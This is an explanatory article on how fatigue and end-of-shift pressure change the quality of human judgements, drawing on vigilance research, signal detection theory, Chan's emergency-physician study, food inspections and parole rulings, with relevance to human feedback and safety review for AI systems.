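# Fatigue and end-of-shift effects on the quality of human ratings and reviews

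## Why judgements may change over a shift, and how to tell

Many jobs consist of judging one item after another for hours, such as reading mammograms, marking essays, deciding whether a web page answers a search query, or choosing the better of two chatbot replies. People who do this work are called raters, or reviewers if they can also block an item. They work in shifts, which have a set start and end, and each shift contains sessions, which are stretches of work without a long break. Researchers in several fields have asked whether an item that comes up late in a shift gets the same judgement it would have got early. Some studies find that quality declines, but some careful ones find no decline. When there is a decline, quite different causes can produce the same pattern in the data.

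AI developers rely on such judgements at several points. People label the examples a model learns from. They also give preference ratings, which record which of two or more outputs they judge better, and developers use these to train or evaluate the model. In safety review, people inspect content, code or actions and decide whether to stop them. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call human judgement critical at every stage of training a model to behave as people want. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and supervisors' lack of expertise to verify the work. Of these, working hours most directly affect attention and throughput.

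Random errors do modest harm to a training signal because they tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a model trained on errors that consistently favour one direction learns that bias. AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists limited attention among the sources of such systematic error. It also describes an auditor checking an AI system's work for rare failures, who finds it hard to stay attentive because nearly all the items are fine. In a companion workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback signals measure, and observe that researchers have rarely applied decades of work on biased judgement to ratings of open-ended text.

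Figures on how much fatigue harms labelling are hard to find. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that assigns labelling work according to raters' mood and tiredness. Its designers found no such figures in the literature they reviewed, so their illustration assumes that a rater's performance drops by 2% at each fatigue threshold.

### Five explanations for a late change

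Fatigue is a loss of capacity or willingness to make an effort. It grows with time on task (the time since the rater began the shift or session) and eases with rest. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, separate physical from mental fatigue and add eye strain for people who read images. They also report that performance in laboratory tests tends to improve over the day and fall during the night, perhaps with a dip after lunch. A rater on a night shift may therefore get worse for reasons that have little to do with the hours worked.

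Pressure to leave on time can also change judgements. A rater with forty minutes left may hurry, or prefer whichever decision closes a case fastest. This is an end-of-shift effect because it depends on the time left, not the time already worked. When all shifts are the same length, the effects of time left and time worked cannot be separated, since every hour worked is an hour less to go. Researchers studying emergency physicians have therefore used variation in shift length to separate them.

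Habituation is a fall in scrutiny that comes from having seen many similar items pass without trouble, over days or months. The reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless code changes is the standard worry. (Psychologists also use the word for something much faster, the brain's weakening response to a repeated stimulus, which Jane Mackworth proposed in the 1960s as a cause of failing attention.)

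Growing skill usually counteracts fatigue. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on attention during long watches, recounts a 1961 symposium at which a participant reported that practice from one day to the next brought more correct detections and fewer false ones. If a novice gains about as much from practice as they lose to tiredness, their accuracy stays flat and the fatigue goes unnoticed. Learning can also look like decline. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies found strong support for the idea that observers start out expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they adjust to the true rate. Their reports can therefore drop late in a session even if they aren't tired.

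The remaining explanation is that later cases differ from earlier ones, while the rater stays the same. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton give a cautionary example from British hospitals. An analysis found more deaths among patients admitted at weekends, and the finding became a rationale for seven-day working, although those patients were more severely ill to begin with. The order of cases on a court's daily list raises a similar problem.

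These explanations make different predictions, and a study that can check even two of the columns below will rule some of them out.

| Explanation | After a break | In shifts of different length | In the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Judgement recovers, at least in part | The decline follows hours worked: hour six looks the same in an eight-hour and a twelve-hour shift, and the longer shift ends worse | The decline continues, with no sudden step |
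| Pressure to leave on time | No recovery, since the finishing time has not moved | The change comes at the same distance from the end, whatever the length | Most of the change falls here |
| Habituation | An hour's rest does little; finding a real problem may restore scrutiny | Length matters only through the number of trouble-free items | Nothing special |
| Growing skill | The gain persists | The gain follows the total number of items rated, and is largest in novices | As good as before or better, and often faster |
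| Different mix of cases | No effect, unless the queue changes meanwhile | The change follows the clock or the queue, not the rater's own hours | A change only if unusual cases gather there; random order removes it |

Judgements may change for more than one reason in the same shift. For example, if accuracy recovers after a break, that is evidence of fatigue, but raters may also rush at the end of the shift.

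### Mackworth's clock

Experiments on how attention declines over time began with a wartime problem. On long flights over the Bay of Biscay, British radar observers missed more blips from German submarines as their watch went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, relates that the Royal Air Force asked for a study, which Norman Mackworth took on.

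*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes how Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a clock. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face, one step a second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred steps, and the participant had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

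Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more gradually over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over a long watch the vigilance decrement. People who took the half-hour break recovered completely. Another group waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. A further group knew in advance that more signals would come when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference.

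The telephone result suggests that willingness or arousal must play some part, because a message gives no rest and so could not restore a depleted supply of attention. This is why the definition of fatigue above covers both capacity and willingness.

Many later experiments have confirmed the vigilance decrement that Mackworth found with his clock test, but it happens too early to explain, by itself, a drop in the eighth hour of a rating shift. In Teichner's 1974 survey, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. If the vigilance decrement affects rating work at all, it should appear within each session and start again after each break.

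The task also differs because a skip of the pointer is over in a second, whereas an essay or an X-ray stays on the screen until the rater decides. Donald Broadbent, a central figure in the early research, concluded in 1971 that people do not get worse over time at detecting signals that remain in view. Adams and co-workers had people watch complex displays with 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline in performance over several hours, although participants missed signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then held steady.

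### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who catches fewer bad items late in the day may have become worse at telling good items from bad, or may now want more evidence before flagging an item. Signal detection theory, which Broadbent and others brought into this field in the early 1960s, separates these two explanations.

Suppose that every item gives the reviewer some impression of how bad it is. Impressions of good items and of bad items each follow a normal curve, with a higher average for the bad items. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it measures how well the reviewer tells good items from bad. The criterion is how bad an item must seem before the reviewer flags it. If the criterion lies *k* standard deviations above the average for good items, the reviewer wrongly flags a share Φ(−*k*) of good items and catches a share Φ(d′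 − *k*) of bad ones, where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal curve below a point.

An alert reviewer who catches 90% of bad items and wrongly flags 10% of good ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a criterion at 1.28, midway between the averages. Now let the criterion alone rise by 0.5. The catch rate drops to about 78% and false flags to about 4%. Let sensitivity alone fall instead, to 1.8, with the criterion still midway. The catch rate drops to about 82%, and false flags climb to about 18%. Applied to 1,000 items of which 50 are bad, the three sets of rates look like this:

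| Reviewer | Bad items caught | Bad items missed | Good items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| Stricter criterion | 39 | 11 | about 36 |
| Lower sensitivity | 41 | 9 | about 175 |

A supervisor can tell the second and third rows apart only by the false alarms, because the catch rate falls by about the same amount in both. But the example depends on where the less sensitive reviewer is assumed to set the criterion. If it stayed at 1.28 above the average good item, false alarms would remain at 10% and the catch rate would fall to 70%.

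Medical writers use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the catch rate, and they use "specificity" to mean the share of good items that pass. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines the vigilance decrement as a decrease in sensitivity or an increase in specificity, so the definition includes cases where only the criterion shifts.

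Researchers have disagreed for sixty years about which of the two changes in practice, sensitivity or strictness. In 1977 Swets, one of the developers of the theory, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people reliably become stricter with time, and that this often explains the whole decline. In 1995, however, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, averaging 0.73 on their standardised scale. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that much of the apparent loss was an artefact of tasks in which people almost never raise a false alarm.

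Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad items and wrongly flags one good item in a thousand. Making the criterion stricter by the same 0.5 cuts the catch rate to 78% and false flags to about one in six thousand. In a batch of 950 good items, false flags fall from roughly one to none, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The analyst sees fewer catches but no change in false flags, and wrongly reports a loss of sensitivity.

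Lapses can also distort both measures. If an alert reviewer with the original 90% catch rate and 10% false-flag rate passes 13% of items without looking at them, the catch rate falls to 78% and the false-flag rate to just under 9%. The formulas then give a stricter criterion and a lower d′ of about 2.1, although the reviewer judges the items they look at exactly as before. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three changes at once. When other researchers applied their method to a larger data set, they found lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but that rejecting all such losses goes too far. The evidence for a stricter criterion is more consistent than the evidence for a loss of sensitivity. A stricter criterion matters for safety review, where bad items are rare and a reviewer has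 good reason to expect the next one to be fine.

### Measures of quality

Managers can measure changes over a shift most directly by mixing in check items, which have a known correct score. These must include good items as well as bad ones, so that false alarms can be counted, and they must be spread evenly across the shift. They must also be hard enough for a tired rater to get wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which each rater received 20 items, including 2 check questions chosen from items on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. Such questions can identify raters who have misunderstood the task, but a tired, competent rater will probably still pass them, and two are too few to show a trend. A standard test needs roughly 200 bad check items early in the shift and another 200 late to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%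 in the share of bad items caught. Adding that many changes the job, because people who see more bad items expect more of them and flag more readily.

Agreement between raters is easier to measure, since nobody has to know the right answer, and it is the figure that makers of data sets usually publish. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, show that overall agreement can be high even when agreement on some batches is much lower. Three students labelled some 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, with two rarer labels for mixed and unclear cases. Overall agreement was 0.76 on a scale (kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a score conventionally called excellent, but it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

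The fall in agreement happened over weeks, from March to May, rather than over the hours of a shift, and its cause is less clear. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute and 0.65 on tweets whose labels were more than a day apart, and Abdulmumin and colleagues consider this spread in time the main predictor. But the early batches were the ones the students labelled close together, before tests and deadlines, so the effect of spread is hard to separate from that of the stage of the campaign. The researchers also report that the average run of the same label grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end, which they take as a sign of labelling on autopilot. Tweets in random order, with the finished data set's mix of labels, would give runs of about 1.6, so a modest change in the mix of tweets might account for part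 of the rise.

High agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of careful reviewing when nearly every item passes. Two reviewers who each flag a random 5% of items, without reading any of them, will agree on about 90%. Their kappa would be 0.81 on the version used for the Setswana tweets, which does not lower the score when raters favour one category. Raters whose standards slip together will also continue to agree with one another.

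Rating speed is an unreliable sign of fatigue, because raters may speed up through practice or become less careful at a steady pace. The Setswana students cut their typical gap between labels from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that gain came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most steeply after their pace had levelled off. Growing skill alone could explain the early speed-up. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each, and the researchers logged the time per pair to watch for fatigue. Median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the ratings of one very fast participant, partly because the participant was a professional reader and partly because their pace never wavered. The steady pace is fair evidence that the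 participant didn't rush towards the end, but it doesn't show that they read the sixtieth pair as carefully as the first.

Repeat ratings compare a rater's judgements of the same item at different times. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports a small trial, with five people per rating method, in which raters judged 10% of the examples again after a week. To detect a change over the shift, a manager would have to give a rater the same item early in one day's shift and late in another's, and vary which came first. A consistent difference would reveal drift, a gradual change in the scores a rater gives to items of equal quality, but not which score was right.

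How tired people say they are is a poor substitute for any of these. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found very little research connecting scores on fatigue scales with detection or error rates in radiology. Later outcomes, such as a cancer that surfaces after a clear scan or a fault in code that a reviewer approved, are closest to what matters. But they take time to appear, and serious misses are so rare that a study needs a very large sample. Many preference ratings have no later outcome that would show a developer that the rater picked the worse of two answers near the end of a shift.

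## Emergency physicians near the end of a shift

Emergency departments keep records of what happens to patients after physicians make their decisions, whereas rating work usually has no record of what happened afterwards. The computer system logs when each patient arrived, which physician took the case, which tests and treatments the patient had, whether they were admitted to a ward or sent home, and whether they died or came back in the following weeks. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, David Chan (2015) used seven and a half years of these records from one American hospital to study how physicians' decisions change as they near the end of a shift.

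His data cover 372,224 visits and 23,990 shifts of 7 to 12 hours, worked by 102 physicians. The shifts also differed in overlap, the time when the next physician is already on duty but the current one may not yet leave. There were 35 combinations of shift length and overlap at the start and end. Physicians who still have patients when their shift ends normally stay to finish with them, reportedly for two to three hours, without extra pay.

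The figures below come from the 2015 working paper unless stated otherwise. The abstract of the final version, published in *Econometrica* (Chan, 2018), lowered one headline estimate from eight to "more than six", so other figures may have changed too.

### Why rushing is hard to police

A manager can see from the records that a patient stayed for ninety minutes and had a CT scan, but not what the physician learned from talking to the patient and examining them. This makes it hard to judge afterwards whether ninety minutes was enough.

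Chan builds a model on this gap. The physician first decides whether to accept a patient, then how long to observe the patient and which tests to order, and finally whether to admit the patient to a ward or send them home. Once she has accepted, her payoff is

*y* − *L* + λ(*V* − *C*)

where *y* is her fixed pay for the shift, *L* is the value of the free time she loses by staying late, *V* is the value of making the right decision about the patient, and *C* is the cost of tests and treatment. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 she gives the patient's and the hospital's interests their full due, and at lower values she gives too much weight to getting home.

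*L* is zero for any work she can finish before the shift ends, so a new patient takes up her free time only if they arrive late. The model therefore predicts shorter stays for late arrivals. It doesn't predict whether she orders more tests or fewer, because a scan can replace an hour of watching how a stomach pain develops, but some tests are useful only if she has time to follow them up. Admissions should usually rise, because sending a sick patient home does more harm than admitting a healthy one, and a physician who has learned too little to be sure will tend to admit.

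Physicians in this hospital rarely hand patients to a colleague, because the colleague would have to relearn what the first physician already knows and may resent the extra work. Without these drawbacks, handoffs would solve the problem. Overtime pay set at exactly the right rate would also work in theory, but Chan considers it impractical because the hospital cannot tell how long each patient needs and so cannot judge the hours it would be paying for. Managers can, however, see and influence how many new patients each physician takes on.

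### Separating hours worked from hours left

Suppose a patient arrives at 4:30 p.m., when one physician is working from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. and another from noon to 9 p.m. Comparing the two removes the effect of the time of day, because both would see the patient at the same hour, with the same laboratory queues. But the first physician has worked eight and a half hours and has half an hour left, while the second has worked four and a half hours and has four and a half left. A difference in their care could come from tiredness or from the wish to leave.

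Suppose another physician works from ten to five. She also has half an hour left, but she has worked only six and a half hours. If she treats the patient as the eight-to-five physician does, time left is what matters, but if she treats the patient more like someone six and a half hours into a nine-hour shift, time worked matters more.

Chan makes all such comparisons at once with a regression of the form

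log(length of stay) = α(hours left) + γ(hours worked) + patient + calendar + location + staff + error

Both α and γ take a separate value for each hour, so neither effect has to be linear. The patient terms include age, severity and diagnoses, and the calendar terms cover hour of the day, day of the week and month. With the staff terms included, the estimates are comparisons of the same physician, working with the same assistants, at different times relative to the end of a shift.

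A weakness of the method in this hospital is that about 90% of the shifts lasted nine hours, so the separation depends on the remaining 2,500 or so. The method also works only if a given number of hours tires a physician equally regardless of when the shift ends, but a physician expecting a twelve-hour shift may pace herself from the start.

Chan also estimated the effect separately for shifts of seven or eight hours, nine hours and ten hours. In each group, length of stay fell at about the same time before the end of the shift, and therefore after different numbers of hours worked. This pattern fits pressure to leave on time and is hard to explain by fatigue alone.

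### Care in the last hour

The table compares patients who arrived in each of the last four hours of the shift with patients who arrived at least seven hours before it ended, controlling for hours worked and the other terms in the regression.

| Time before the end of the shift | Length of stay | Orders for tests and treatment | Admissions (percentage points) | Log of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
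| Last hour | 44% shorter | +1.4 | +5.7 | +0.21 |
| Second-last hour | 25% shorter | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.03 |
| Third-last hour | 12% shorter | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.01 |
| Fourth-last hour | 9% shorter | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.03 |

The last-hour fall in length of stay is 0.59 in logs, which would cut a typical patient's stay from about 2 hours 50 minutes to 1 hour 35. The 1.4 extra orders are an increase of about a tenth on the average of 13.5 per patient, and the 5.7-percentage-point rise in admissions is an increase of about a fifth on the average rate of 27%. Before the last hour, only the fall in length of stay is distinguishable from zero.

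*Clocking Out* (2014), a conference abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of the same study, reports a larger effect, with patients who arrive in the last hour discharged 72% sooner. Before Chan adjusts for hours worked, the working paper's log coefficient is −0.72, which corresponds to a stay about half as long. The 72% may be this coefficient read as a percentage.

Adjusting for hours worked only moves the last-hour estimate from −0.72 to −0.59, so tiredness can explain little of it. Tiredness could explain a larger share earlier on, since the same adjustment cuts the third-last-hour estimate by about half, from −0.26 to −0.12. But hours worked also reflect more than tiredness, because a physician several hours into a shift has more unfinished patients than one who has just arrived.

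Stays shorten gradually over four hours, but orders, admissions and costs jump only in the last. Chan's explanation is that physicians have fewer patients at once near the end of a shift, so they can give each patient as much attention in a shorter stay. To check this, he divided each stay by the average number of patients the physician had during it. This adjusted time per patient did not fall until the last hour, when it dropped by about 13%, so the shorter stays before then were not evidence of rushing.

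The timing of orders also suggests that tests replaced observation. In the last hour, a smaller share of the stay came before the first order, when the physician is likely to be interviewing the patient, and between the first and last orders, when she would be watching how the patient responds.

Physicians seldom take new patients in the last hour of a shift, so all the results for that hour rest on about 900 patients over seven and a half years, or about 0.25% of visits. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in admissions runs from about 1 to 10 percentage points, so it is reasonably certain that admissions rise, but not by how much.

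### When a colleague has already arrived

Physicians in this hospital took the most new patients near the start of the shift, at a peak of two to three an hour. Their intake dropped sharply in the hour before a colleague was due and came close to zero in the last two to three hours of the shift. When no colleague was taking over the same part of the department, the physician could not leave new patients to somebody else, and the triage nurse, who assesses and directs arriving patients, began to send fewer at least four hours before the shift ended.

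Shift overlap determines how long a physician can spend winding down. If a colleague arrives four hours before her shift ends, the colleague can take most of the new patients while she finishes with her own, but with a one-hour overlap she is the only one taking new patients until the last hour. Chan compared shifts with no overlap, one hour, and two hours or more. Nearly nine in ten shifts in the longest group had at least four hours of overlap, so the study provides little evidence about overlaps of two or three hours.

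Patients' stays became shorter towards the end of the shift in all three groups, but orders, admissions and costs rose in the last hour only when the overlap was one hour or none. If the extra orders came from late patients needing more tests, or from tired physicians ordering more, they should have appeared regardless of when the colleague arrived. Chan argues that, after controlling for hours worked, the number of patients and the time since the colleague arrived, overlap changes only the hour at which the physician may go home. A patient's medical needs do not depend on that hour, so he treats the extra tests and admissions as waste.

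The statistical support for this contrast is weaker than the description suggests. In the last hour of shifts with short or no overlap, workload-adjusted time per patient fell by 0.17 log points (standard error 0.07). With long overlap it fell by 0.03 (standard error 0.11), but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 0.17. The gap is much clearer in a simpler regression without the patient and staff terms, where the change was −0.34 with short or no overlap and +0.03 with long overlap. The hospital also did not assign overlaps at random, and the statistical controls can remove only the differences between shifts that Chan's data record.

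Long overlap may also have a drawback. Before the last hour, physicians with long overlap spent somewhat more time per patient than usual, with no matching change in orders, admissions or costs. This could be careful work, or it could be what Chan calls foot-dragging. In *Teamwork and Moral Hazard* (2016), he found that physicians keep patients longer when they expect more work to come. Still having a patient gives them a reason not to take another. Physicians who divided patients among themselves did this less than those who were assigned patients by a nurse, apparently because colleagues can see who is really busy.

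In a talk summarized in Smith School of Business' *How Shiftwork Distorts Patient Care*, Chan suggests that hospitals schedule overlapping shifts. Overlap helps because physicians can finish long cases without starting new ones, so it may not help people who rate chatbot answers, which take only minutes each.

### The cost of sending more patients late

Physicians who stop taking patients two hours before they may leave look idle, and a manager might want to give them more work. Chan used a simulation to estimate what would happen. He first estimated from the records how many new patients a physician receives in each quarter of an hour, given the time left and the number already in hand. He then estimated how likely the physician is to discharge each patient in each quarter of an hour. For every alternative policy he shifted the flow of new patients, as if the end of the shift were up to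 four hours further away or nearer, and let the simulated physicians discharge patients according to their usual habits. He ran each policy 100 times and added up three costs:

- Physicians' time, at $120 an hour. A policy with less late intake costs more here, because the next physician has to start earlier.
- Patients' time, at $20 an hour.
- Hospital resources such as tests, nursing and beds. These rise by 1.15% for each 1% fall in time per patient, a ratio he took from the changes in the last hour.

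A policy that made physicians stay an extra hour led them to use about $5,500 more in hospital resources per shift. In Chan's simulation, total costs rose whether the hospital assigned more or fewer patients late in the shift, so the existing pattern was close to the cheapest, even when he valued physicians' time at $600 an hour. Chan calls the pattern approximately "second-best optimal", meaning about as good as a manager can achieve without dictating how physicians treat each patient. If managers could dictate that too, physicians should accept more patients late in the shift than they do.

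The same simulation compares the extra resources physicians use with the free time they gain by finishing sooner. Up to the normal finishing time, they spend less than $120 of the hospital's money to save themselves an hour. One hour past that time, they spend $990 to save an hour, about eight times their wage. In the model, this gives a λ of 0.12, which means they then weigh the hospital's costs at about an eighth of their own. The estimate changed between versions, and the published abstract of Chan's article gives "more than six times" the wage, which changes the size of the imbalance but not the argument.

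The $5,500 estimate is less certain than the finding that intake falls. The ratio of 1.15 comes from the last hour of the shift, when there are few patients, but the simulation applies it to policies that would put many more patients in that hour. Physicians might also change their habits if late patients became routine, for example by handing over more of them. The simulation assumes that patients' health would not suffer, which favours policies with more late intake, yet those policies still come out more expensive.

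### Healthier patients, rushed patients or worse care

Chan tested in several ways whether stays were shorter near the end of a shift because physicians picked easy cases, rather than because they rushed. Patients who arrived near the end were slightly healthier on the measures he had, which predicted stays 5.4% shorter in the last hour, compared with an actual fall of 44%. The same measures also predicted fewer orders, fewer admissions and lower costs, so picking easy cases would have made the rise in all three look smaller. Adding diagnoses and other details that physicians usually learn only after accepting a patient hardly changed the prediction. This suggests that physicians weren't choosing patients based on signs missing from the records.

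Another test estimates how strong the hidden selection would have to be to explain the whole effect. For the last hour, it would have to be 475 times as strong as the selection on characteristics in the records. This ratio is so large mainly because the test divides by the measured selection, which was close to zero in the last hour. For the second-last hour, the ratio is about 14, which is still reassuring.

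The most convincing check removes the effect of physicians choosing their patients. Chan averaged the length of stay of all patients who arrived at the department in the same hour, whoever treated them, because physicians can choose among waiting patients but can't control who arrives. When more of the physicians on duty were near the end of their shifts, the average stay was shorter by almost exactly the amount his estimates predicted (a slope of 1.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). This check covers only length of stay. For the extra orders and admissions, the evidence against selection is the direction of the small differences between patients.

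It is less clear whether the late patients got worse care. Their rates of death within 30 days and return visits within 14 days did not change significantly. But 1.8% of all patients died within 30 days, and the estimate for the last hour is imprecise enough to be compatible with a rise to about 3%. The estimate for return visits was slightly lower, but patients who have been admitted are less likely to reappear at the emergency department anyway. No independent physician reviewed the cases to decide which patients had needed a bed. The study therefore shows that decisions changed and became more expensive, but not that they became less accurate.

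In signal detection terms, admitting a patient is like flagging an item. Physicians flagged more near the end of a shift, whereas people who watch for rare signals tend to flag less over time. In Chan's model, the difference comes from who has to do the work that the cautious choice creates. Admitting a borderline patient lets the emergency physician finish sooner and passes the remaining work to the ward. In a job where flagging an item means writing a report before leaving, the same pressure to finish could lead people to flag fewer items.

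An end-of-shift effect does not have to be selfish or even deliberate. Chan notes that colleagues may see staying very late as a sign of incompetence, that people may treat the official finishing time as a promise, and that they may underestimate how long their remaining work will take. Any of these would produce the same pattern in his data. The records also reflect the work of teams, since junior doctors wrote most of the orders and the physician in charge wrote at least one order in only 35% of visits.

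### Evidence from other emergency departments

Joseph, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency physicians' active patient queues over the course of a shift*, offer a more innocent explanation for the falling intake. They followed 64 physicians through 9,822 shifts of eight or nine hours at three community hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and counted the patients each physician was treating during each hour. The number rose over the first several hours, levelled off in the middle of the shift and declined in the final hours. Physicians seem to take new patients until their roster is full, and then mainly when another patient leaves.

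On this account, much of the drop in new patients after the first hours comes from physicians being fully occupied. That cannot explain the final hours, when physicians have fewer patients in hand, and the finding for those hours agrees with Chan's. Joseph and colleagues found that working alone or with others had little effect on the number of patients in hand, while in Chan's study the overlap between shifts clearly changed when physicians stopped taking new patients. The two findings can both be true, because a colleague who is simply present does not have the same effect as one who has come to take over. Chan's physicians also ended their shifts with about four patients in hand under most overlaps, and with about six when the overlap was one hour. Joseph and colleagues measured workload, not the quality of decisions, and shifts of eight and nine hours make it hard to separate the effect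 of time worked from that of time left.

*Time-Varying Physician Productivity and Implications for Emergency Department Modeling and Staffing* reaches a similar conclusion about intake in a Canadian department. There, hours since the start of the shift best predicted how many new patients a physician saw. The researchers then calculated that a physician who wants to treat as many patients as possible but avoid handovers and overtime should change the rate of intake over the shift.

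Studies disagree about whether physicians order more or fewer tests late in a shift. *Impact of time-of-shift on diagnostic service requests in a pediatric emergency department* reports over 10% more diagnostic service requests in the last four hours of 12-hour shifts, which resembles Chan's result. The researchers suggest that workload and decision fatigue make physicians less able to discriminate, so they rely on tests. But those hours are both the most tiring and the closest to going home, and the researchers did not check whether the extra requests were appropriate.

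*Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* found the opposite, with less imaging later in the shift. Physicians there normally hand their remaining patients to the next physician. The researchers suggest that physicians may hesitate to order scans whose results they would have to leave to a colleague, but they could not separate this from the effect of a growing workload. Still, physicians at Chan's hospital usually stay until they have finished, and one would expect the two hospitals' results to differ in this way if local handover customs determine which choice gets a physician home sooner.

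A growing caseload may have a separate effect. *Decision Fatigue in Physicians*, a preliminary paper by Ye, Yi and Zhong, examined 240,000 emergency visits and found that when physicians had more patients, they admitted fewer, ordered less and kept patients for a shorter time. More patients returned afterwards, and more died. The results held when the analysis used only changes in caseload associated with the number of ambulance arrivals, which physicians do not control. A break reduced the effects, as expected if fatigue causes them. Stays were shorter both when caseloads were heavy and when shifts were nearing their end, but admissions and orders fell with a heavy caseload and rose near the end of a shift.

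## Food inspectors and parole judges

A food-safety inspector who cites a violation must explain it to whoever runs the kitchen and, if time permits, also trains staff on it. This training is additional effort, according to barfblog's *Improving food inspections through effective scheduling*. An inspector in a hurry therefore has a reason to cite fewer violations, whereas emergency physicians near the end of a shift admit more patients.

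In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) studied thousands of inspections and found that food inspectors cited fewer violations after they had done other inspections that day, and when an inspection might run past their usual finishing time. Inspectors also cited more violations after visiting an establishment with poor or worsening compliance, and bad results at one establishment affected the next inspection more than good results did.

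Tiredness could explain the effect of earlier inspections, and the wish to go home could explain the effect of a late finish. Neither explains why a dirty kitchen leads to more citations at the next place they inspect. What inspectors have just seen seems to change how hard they look or how much evidence they need to cite a violation.

Food inspectors make few judgements in a day compared with raters. In their *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel count 5,328 inspections that were the inspector's first of the day and 3,618 that were the second. On 1,790 days the inspector made only one visit. The study is therefore better evidence about the first few judgements of a day than about the fiftieth.

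Later inspections may also find fewer violations because kitchens that expect an inspector clean up, even if the inspector is as careful as before. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (2021) reports 21% more demerits and 31% more critical violations when an establishment was inspected first, as a surprise, than when the same establishment was inspected later. Because the paper compares each establishment with itself (using establishment fixed effects), the result cannot come from dirtier kitchens being inspected first. Warnings between kitchens would not explain why citations fall when an inspection might overrun, so that finding is better evidence of a change in the inspector.

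Ibanez and Toffel estimate that changes to schedules could uncover hundreds of thousands of violations a year that inspectors in the United States now miss. According to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018), these changes could prevent 19 million illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospital stays. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has estimated that the country has about 48 million foodborne illnesses a year, so rearranging inspectors' days would have to prevent two in five of them, which is hard to believe. The direction of the findings is more credible than these totals, which also depend on the assumption that the stricter inspection is the correct one.

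Ibanez and Toffel propose rescheduling inspections so that inspectors make fewer visits in a day and avoid visits likely to run late. Their findings also suggest starting with establishments that have poor records, because a bad result makes the inspector stricter at the next stop. But this order would make fatigue harder to study, because citations would fall over the day even if the inspectors never tired.

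### Parole rulings between meals

A similar problem with the order of cases affects the best-known study of judgement over a working day. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days. The judges presided over two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Nearly four-fifths of the rulings were on requests for parole, and the rest were on changes to the terms of parole or imprisonment, such as removing a tracking device or moving to another prison. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, in three sessions separated by a morning snack and lunch.

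At the start of a session, judges granted about 65% of requests. The share fell steadily to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the meal. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often at the start of sessions than at the end. Danziger and colleagues suggest that making repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier ruling of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written decisions were about half as long. Almost half of the refusals were postponements.

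A fatigue explanation predicts recovery after a break. But every break included a meal, so Danziger and colleagues could not separate the effect of food from that of rest or a better mood. They also had no measure of how tired the judges were. When they analyzed the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed together, only the number of cases mattered. Because the two measures rose together (a correlation of 0.72), this is weak evidence that deciding is more tiring than sitting.

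The fall is also less dramatic than the famous graph suggests. The graph covers the first 95% of the cases in each session. In their supplement, Danziger and colleagues report that the fall is about 45 percentage points, rather than 65, when only the first 80% are counted. The drop to nearly zero therefore depends on the relatively few long sessions.

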